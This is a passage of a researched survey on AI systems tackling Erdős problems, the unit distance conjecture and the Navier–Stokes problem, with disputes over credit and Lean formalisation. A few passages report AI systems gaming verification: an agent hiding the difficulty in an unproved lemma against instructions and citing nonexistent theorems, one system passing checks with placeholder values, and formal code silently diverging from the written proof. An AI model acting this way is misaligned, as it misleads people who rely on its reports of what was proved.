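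If the walk starts at a suitably random, large enough number, its chance of passing through a large number a is close to 1/(a log a), which is what a contributes to the score. Each number on the walk is divisible by all the later ones, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances for all the members therefore add up to at most 1, and the set's score is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as the numbers grow.

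The resulting paper, which Price and Barreto wrote with Tao, Lichtman and others, appeared in May. Gauss, an agent from Math Inc., wrote a Lean proof of about 4,000 lines. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a second formalisation by a different system, and adds that the same method settles several conjectures at once. People chose the problem, recognised the answer's value and made it readable, but the decisive idea seems to have come from the model.

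### Successes against attempts

This success took a single prompt, but Price regularly tried Erdős problems on the model, and that count leaves out his other attempts. Tao's public wiki of AI contributions helps put such results in proportion. It lists separately the solutions that AI tools produced, the earlier solutions they found, and the existing proofs they formalised. For new solutions, it records whether each is full or partial and whether AI worked alone or with people. It also notes when earlier literature is found afterwards. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the wiki, with data up to 30 June 2026, as a register of very mixed activity, so its entries don't give a success rate.

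By February 2026, according to Scientific American, the wiki credited AI tools with helping to reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly through literature search. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) put the number of original, valid proofs at "at least two". Feng and colleagues counted eight at about the same time, which suggests how much the total depends on what counts as original.

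The site's count of solved problems, which includes solutions by people, grew faster in 2026. Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025. Between late January and August 2026, the count rose from 483 to 565, roughly twice as many per month, leaving 652 problems open.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open, and they published the outcome of every attempt. Aletheia checked its own answers, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

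| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to what Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a misprinted, incomplete or misread version of the problem, often one with a trivial answer. The slowest step for the researchers was finding out whether a solution already existed. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five because they found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. Three of those five answered only part of a problem, and the researchers judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Quanta Magazine later put the count at four.

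Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of language-model attempts on Erdős problems shows a similar success rate of 1 to 2%, mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* explains the review labels, which include "technicality", for an answer that fits the wording but misses the intended problem, and "known", for one that reproduces an existing result. Tao estimated in January that current tools could solve about 1 to 2% of the open problems with minimal human help.

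In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) removed one source of error by accepting only Lean proofs. They ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement. In this agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proofs with gaps, revise them in response to Lean's error messages, and can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof. Because unfinished proofs have no score, a cheaper model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The agent converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to decide which drafts to develop.

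The agent solved nine, or one for every 39 attempted. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts. Two of the nine are variants of the listed question. One of the better ones is problem 125. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the numbers that use only those digits in base 4. The question was whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. The agent proved that they don't. Where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, gaps in A and B line up, and the proof uses this repeatedly to thin out the sums.

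The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of sequences with their known and suspected properties. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms, and people reviewed the statements it then proved.

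Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of each Erdős solution at a few hundred dollars. That figure excludes the 344 problems the agent failed to solve, on which it could continue for up to 3,000 rounds of drafting. A much simpler agent, with Gemini and Lean but no rankings or AlphaProof, later solved the same nine problems. It cost more on the hardest ones, and the researchers tried it only on problems they already knew were solvable.

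When the agent failed, it often pushed the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when told not to. It also relied on nonexistent theorems that it claimed were in the literature. Lean catches both faults, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. The agent first proved versions of problems 125 and 741 that used the wrong notion of density, and had to solve them again after people corrected the statements.

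### Easy, or only neglected?

These numbers support the view that the successes were modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that people generally regard the problems solved in January as relatively easy. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions that Aletheia did. They also suspect that people had already found many of the solutions but thought them too minor to publish. Tao has noticed that solutions tend to be simpler when AI contributes more to them. He attributes this partly to selection, since people can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems with little effort.

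Problem 1196 had not been neglected. Specialists had worked on it, one of them had recently proved a closely related conjecture, and they had all begun with the same standard moves. It is harder to say whether the problem was easy. Tao thinks it was "maybe easier than expected", and that people had made a slight wrong turn at the first move. But he could only judge this once a proof existed, and a problem that looks easy afterwards may still have needed an idea the experts lacked. He and Lichtman also see further uses for the method, which is rare among these results, although Tao considers its long-term significance undecided.

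This case shows that a model with a success rate of 1 or 2% can still produce something experts want to learn from, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often a model will find a route that specialists missed. A few weeks later, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, one of Erdős's best-known questions, which he had posed in 1946.

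## The unit distance conjecture: an 80-year-old problem in geometry

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* starts with nine points. A line of nine points with unit gaps has 8 such pairs, and a 3×3 grid with the same spacing has 12, two in each row and two in each column.

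A large square grid gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. Erdős noticed that a longer distance works better. A point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs.

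Other distances do better still. Suppose k is a product of t different primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. A grid point then has 4 × 2ᵗ neighbours at distance √k, or 32 for k = 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105. But √k must fit inside the grid, so t can grow only about as fast as log n / log log n. The result is roughly

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c > 0. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent sinks towards 1.

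Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In the strict form of the conjecture, the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. In the looser form, the exponent only has to tend to 1 as n grows. Mathematicians could prove only a much weaker limit. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter showed that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since. As Tao explains in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), this limit is the best possible if a parabola replaces the unit circle in the problem, so an improvement would have to use something special about circles.

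On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture in both forms. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart.

### How the construction beats the grid

The proof in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* generalises Erdős's grid. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind, with a and b whole, are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes factor further among them:

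5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

The two factors in each pair are mirror images and have the same length. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 can give (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both of length √65. With t primes there are 2ᵗ such choices, which is why a grid point has so many neighbours at one distance. More choices of this kind require more primes, and therefore a bigger grid.

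The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field is what you get by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as √3 or i, to the fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, so the field of numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, has degree 2. The construction has four steps.

1. **Choose a field.** Start with a field L of degree f that consists of real numbers in every possible representation, and add i. Choose L so that each of t fixed primes splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors. There are now 2^(tf) choices instead of 2ᵗ.
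2. **Turn the choices into steps of length 1.** The factors in such a field are generally ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to an actual number α. At least 2^(tf)/h of the choices must share a class, so comparing them with one of their number gives that many values of α. Dividing each α by its mirror image gives a number u of length exactly 1.
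3. **Build a lattice.** The field's own whole numbers can't serve as a grid in the plane, because they come arbitrarily close together, as the numbers a + b√2 do on a line. But there are f essentially different ways to place the field in the complex plane. Using all f positions of a number as its coordinates spreads the numbers out into a lattice, a regular grid in 2f dimensions. A fixed common denominator makes room for the steps u, which have length 1 in every coordinate.
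4. **Cut and project.** Keep the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within some radius R, after shifting the lattice to a suitable position. Then discard every coordinate except the first. No two points land on the same spot, and each step u between two kept points becomes a unit segment in the plane.

The number of points n is at most e^(Bf), where B doesn't depend on f. On average each point has at least e^(γf/2) others one step away, where

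γ = t log 2 − log H

and H^f is an upper limit on h. If γ is positive, the average number of neighbours is therefore at least n^(γ/2B), a fixed power of n.

The proof still needs fields of ever larger degree in which the same primes keep splitting and h does not grow too fast. The main tool comes from Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, who showed in 1964 that a finite group of a certain type with d generators needs more than d²/4 relations, which are equations its generators satisfy. A group of this type with fewer relations must be infinite, and when it describes the symmetries of a tower of number fields, the tower never ends. Forcing a prime to split adds three relations. Starting from ℓ auxiliary primes, about ℓ²/100 primes can be forced to split while the tower stays infinite, and log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so γ is positive for large enough ℓ. The proof then fixes such an ℓ and uses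 fields higher and higher in the tower.

According to Tao, Erdős's grid construction keeps the degree of the field fixed and uses more and more primes, whereas the new proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow.

### Better exponents and simpler proofs

The model did not calculate δ. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and found that a single splitting prime, such as 101, is enough if its factors can be used repeatedly. Their version gives δ ≈ 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so small that n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

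Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014114. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, then used a computer search to find better parameters than Sawin's. Within a week of the announcement, contributors to online forums had claimed further gains, several with help from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The best value in the table *Erdős unit distance exponent* is 0.03583, from a contributor named Naslund, though it is marked as unverified. Sawin also showed that this type of argument can't give a total exponent above about 1.243, which is short of 4/3.

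A later construction, found with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, refutes the strict form of the conjecture more easily. It adds i and the square roots of many primes to the fractions, and lets both the degree and the number of splitting primes grow. This gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. The exponent tends to 1, so the construction doesn't refute the looser conjecture. Tao thinks it could easily have been found first, as a natural halfway point between Erdős's grid and OpenAI's proof.

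L. Alpöge used fields of the same kind to write a one-page disproof of the strict form of the conjecture. Claude, Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex produced a complete Lean version of the disproof, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, in one working day in June.

The full theorem is harder to formalise because Mathlib lacks most of the number theory. When the *LeanMarathon* system tried, it represented the number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed the automatic checks but did not prove the theorem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a successful version in 14,831 lines, and a system called Aleph Prover produced a separate one in about 33,000. Both versions assume the same two published theorems about the tower. Lean has therefore confirmed the model's argument, given those two theorems, which number theorists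 have relied on for decades.

### How the model was run and who checked it

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. In the prompt, another AI system asked for a complete proof or disproof of the strict conjecture and warned that partial progress wouldn't count, without hinting at which answer was right. The model produced its proof in one go, and an AI grader rated it as very likely correct before any person examined it.

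According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They then asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, to check it. Litt knew the theory of infinite towers and quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. Victor Wang, who also checked the proof, thinks it helped that the simplified argument is only a few pages long, because people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

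OpenAI published the prompt and the model's original answer word for word, so readers can compare the answer with the edited paper. It published the reasoning only as a summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which is weaker evidence of how the search went. In the summary, the model tries combinations of arbitrary unit steps, which give only about n log n pairs, and then roots of unity, which do little better. It later observes that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and decides that "number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who studied the reasoning, noted that most of it went into looking for a counterexample, even though experts generally believed the conjecture.

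The announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection or the number the model failed to solve. OpenAI did measure how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computation, but only after it knew that a solution existed. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also helped write the companion paper, warns that a single success doesn't show all the times AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong.

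### Why it ranked above the earlier results

On 16 April, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems. Earlier AI solutions had encouraged the impression that Erdős's questions were trivial and that nobody had tried to answer them, and Bloom wanted to correct it. The list included the unit distance problem, which a model solved a month later.

The clearest difference was how much mathematicians had already worked on the problem. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős returned to it in at least 14 publications and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. That it remained unsolved after so much attention is much stronger evidence of difficulty than the "open" label on Bloom's site.

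Mathematicians also judged the proof by the standards they apply to human work. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. Litt called it the first result AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Quanta Magazine described it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Some of this praise comes from a companion paper that OpenAI requested, and Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to that paper, announced in July that he was joining the company. But the paper also contains the most detailed reservations about the result.

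Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while a counterexample might come from trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom was also somewhat less surprised once he learned that the construction extended Erdős's own. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

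Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try every string of k bits. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes about one bit, although it gives more information to someone who is sure the conjecture is true. Another would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated work on Erdős's related problem of finding the minimum number of different distances among n points. He admits that he is speculating.

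Wood similarly believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. But she adds that nobody had a reason to do so.

The idea seems to have been less obvious than it now looks. Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "very scary" because such arguments are hard to control and often fail. Sawin explains that the natural first experiment is also discouraging. Replacing the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of any other fixed field of this type gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that a sequence of fields would do better. The model may have had an advantage because it kept going and could draw on a branch of mathematics that few geometers use.

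Bloom judges a proof's significance by whether mathematicians learn something new about the problem from it, and here his answer was "a moderated yes". The disproof introduces no new geometric tools, but it shows that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected. Others soon built on the disproof. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. They found sets of real numbers that produce fewer of both than the conjecture allows, though it remains open for whole numbers. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied fields of high degree to another question in geometry. Its author had hoped to reach an exponent of 4/5, and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that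 led to 2/3, the best possible value.

The proof also depends heavily on earlier work by people. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout an infinite tower. Wood objects that the AI paper doesn't properly cite this history. She writes that if a person had left out such references, colleagues would assume they had found the ideas independently, but a model is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to build a headline result, with possible financial benefits, on papers they had made freely available.

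## Navier–Stokes: a prize problem and a dispute over credit

Arguments about credit grew much more heated in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools such as code execution, search or messages to other agents. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather.

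### The equations and the four statements

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, gives the equations for an incompressible fluid. In vector notation they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is a force from outside, such as gravity.

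The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. Its first term accounts for the flow changing over time, and its second accounts for the parcel moving to places where the flow is different. The right side adds up friction with neighbouring fluid, the push from high pressure towards low, and the outside force. The second equation means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it.

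The term (u · ∇)u causes most of the difficulty. It multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own rate of change from place to place, so fast motion can produce still faster motion. A simpler equation shows how this kind of feedback can produce infinite values. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time t = 0.5, 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. A fluid similarly has a finite-time singularity, or blowup, if its speed grows without limit as some fixed moment approaches. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed, and the open question was whether it always prevents a blowup in three dimensions.

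Mathematicians have long known that there is no blowup in two dimensions. In three dimensions, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth for at least a short time, and forever if it starts slowly enough. "Smooth" means that the velocity has derivatives of every order, so it has no jumps or kinks. Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements to settle the remaining cases.

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | What the proof must show |
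|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A flow that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of space | A smooth force may act | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
| D | A flow that repeats in every direction | A smooth force may act | The same as C |

In A and C, the fluid's total kinetic energy must also stay below some fixed limit.

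Proving C does not necessarily refute A. A blowup without any force would do both, since zero counts as a smooth force, but a blowup that depends on a force would prove C and leave A undecided. OpenAI's result is a blowup with a force, and it establishes C and D.

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Some may therefore feel that OpenAI used a loophole, and it isn't clear that anyone can adapt the proof to work without a force. Park (2026) describes the result as a version that doesn't qualify for the prize, but this conflicts with Fefferman's text, which explicitly offers C and D. Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved," according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

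### A vortex that shrinks and speeds up

The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, about 165 pages long, shows that for any viscosity, a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound by time t = 1. The motion stays inside a fixed, bounded region, and the energy remains bounded.

The proof works backwards from the flow to the force. Substituting any incompressible flow and any pressure into the first equation leaves a remainder, and defining the force f as that remainder makes the equations hold automatically. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f and all its derivatives stay finite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit as t approaches 1, and they have to cancel almost perfectly.

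The flow is a vortex. Near its centre, fluid spirals inward and then escapes up and down along the axis, making room for more. Fluid spins faster as it moves inward, as skaters do when they pull in their arms, while viscosity carries some of the spin back out. The core shrinks and becomes narrower relative to its length.

Let τ = 1 − t be the time remaining, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The last column below uses h = 0.005 as an example.

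| Property of the core | Proportional to | Change when τ becomes 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 100 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | about 95 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | about 105 times larger |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | about 87 times smaller |

The energy in the core is roughly its volume times the square of the speed. The volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows, so the energy falls towards zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

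In the ring-shaped region where this vortex meets the slower fluid around it, the terms of the equation don't balance, and the force needed to balance them becomes infinite at t = 1. The proof therefore adds pulses, short-lived ripples that run all the way around the ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid amplifies it, and viscosity then damps it.

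Each pulse has an average velocity of zero around the ring, but it still moves momentum. Fluid moving outward carries more spin than its surroundings and fluid moving inward carries less, so both transport spin outward. The proof arranges two families of pulses so that this transport cancels the infinite part of the missing force. The pulses become finer as the singularity approaches, and further corrections remove the infinite terms that remain.

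So the fluid's own motion produces the violent behavior, while the outside force stays gentle. But OpenAI's system tailored that force to this one flow, which is a fair reason to care more about statement A. The result has no immediate practical consequences. As Quanta Magazine notes, real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

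According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra since 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones, a few other important problems, and a set of easier ones.

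OpenAI divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers asked some groups to prove A or B and others to prove C or D.

One of the easier problems was whether solutions to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found a blowup without any outside force, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

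The group that solved Navier–Stokes had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a Lean proof and get it through the checker. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

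Researchers posed the question and helped the groups share insights, but they didn't write the proof. After the groups had worked separately for a while, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each one and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the researchers to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

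This is a much weaker case for autonomy than the unit distance proof, which a model produced in one go from a single prompt. OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents, but people chose which problem got the computing power and which partial results to circulate. OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison run in which nobody passed ideas between groups, so it's hard to tell how much this steering contributed.

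### What Alpöge and Buckmaster had already done

The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had been working together for about a year, with help from language models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, but they hadn't solved two Millennium problems.

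They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. Tao (2026) describes it as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each correction exponentially until the correction dominates, and then the next round begins. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations. The force needed in each round was smooth, but the infinite sum of these forces was not, and Fefferman's statements require a smooth force.

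On 15 August, Alpöge and Buckmaster found a way to make the total force smooth, and a week later they had a proof that Lean accepted. Buckmaster called a language model's first version of the proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". They were still rewriting it for human readers when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. They released their work just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) lists papers on three systems of fluid equations, with Lean code for others to check. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

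They also believed that they had a blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't verified that proof.

### What the two sides dispute

The two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI says that the rumour helped prompt its effort and that it later realised who the rumour was about. It accepts that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first with the forced Euler result, and nobody claims that the pair had a finished proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

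Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also learned from the rumour which approach to try. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, few people were trying to solve the problem using an outside force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at that approach within days. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI focused on the force after learning of the pair's work.

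OpenAI reasonably answers that it gave its agents all four of Fefferman's statements, two of which allow a force. The agents could also presumably have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers in their copy of the internet. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't say when it shifted agents from one statement to another, so outsiders can't tell whether the rumour influenced that choice.

Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that its Euler proof used totally different means. In both the Navier–Stokes proof and the Spanish method, a larger flow amplifies finer ripples. But Tao stresses that the ripples in the Spanish method barely affect the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on that effect to cancel the infinite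 force. The agents therefore probably did not simply copy the method, though knowing that a forced blowup was within reach may still have helped them.

The more serious concern is about private drafts. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used Codex throughout their project and thought their input was private. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck told him that OpenAI's model had not had access to this material but would not say whether the model's training had included user data. Bubeck later told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

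OpenAI's written denial is more limited. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it is unlikely, but can't be ruled out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that happened, a model could have learned an idea from the drafts without anyone at OpenAI knowing. This would not explain the whole result, since there was no full Navier–Stokes proof to learn from and OpenAI's Euler theorem is a different one, but a useful idea for an approach can help a lot with an open problem.

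The two sides also describe their conversations on 6 September differently. OpenAI says it offered to release the results together and to recognise the pair's priority. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" The published accounts don't settle whether his allegations are true.

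Whoever is right, other researchers now have a reason to be careful. The Week's *Proof* reports that the writer Zeynep Tufekci asked whether OpenAI could even tell if its agents had used the pair's work, and why mathematicians would present early results if an AI company could finish them first. A company could reduce the first worry by keeping users' research out of its training data and letting an outside auditor confirm it. That wouldn't help with rumours, because even a vague report that someone has solved a problem lets others know it is solvable, and a company with 10,000 agents can act on the report within days.

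Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a claim to credit that doesn't depend on what happened to the drafts. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention either of them in its survey of previous work. Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper. Even if the agents didn't use Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, the paper should cite it, because readers need to know that people had already pioneered this approach.

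### The Lean proof and the written proof

OpenAI published Lean code alongside the paper, and the code gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Lean doesn't check that the code follows the argument in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they differ.

An example from their study shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers wrote a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean, it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, even though the written proof was wrong.

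When an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing requires the code to follow the original argument. The system can repair a mistake or replace a step that is awkward to formalise, and Lean will still accept the result.

Bastounis and colleagues examined two places in the Navier–Stokes proof in detail, with GPT-6 Astra's help.

- In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker estimate.
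- In a later step, the paper limits the effect of pressure as part of showing that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code proves a different limit by a different method. Its version includes an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity varies, and the paper's version doesn't follow from it.

The missing derivative is probably harmless, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The second difference is more important, because it means that Lean never checked the paper's argument at that point. Bastounis and colleagues say they are not calling the written proof wrong, and they want mathematicians to review it as they would any other proof. They also expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof, though they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

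Their study also includes a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular paper.

According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This supports the theorem, but mathematicians who want to understand the result have to choose between a readable paper that Lean hasn't checked and Lean-checked code that few people can read.

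### A claim without the outside force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blowup without any outside force. A fluid at rest would stay at rest without a force, so theirs starts with a smooth motion and, according to the paper, reaches infinite speed.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's. If the proof is correct and covers the setting of statement A, it would show that A is false, which OpenAI's proof can't do. It would also answer the version of the question that most experts had in mind. According to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster say that AI helped them throughout.

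The proof depends on a numerical certificate. Such a certificate usually records calculated values with strict limits on their errors, so that other people can repeat the check. Computer-assisted proofs like this are common in the field. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to blow up under the Euler equations. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved the blowup by accounting for every possible error in the calculations.

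Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released their certificate by late November, according to a notice in the paper's repository reported by Hindustan Times. No one outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement in the Lean code matches the actual problem. Until the certificate is public, other mathematicians can read the argument but can't verify the calculation it rests on.

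## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

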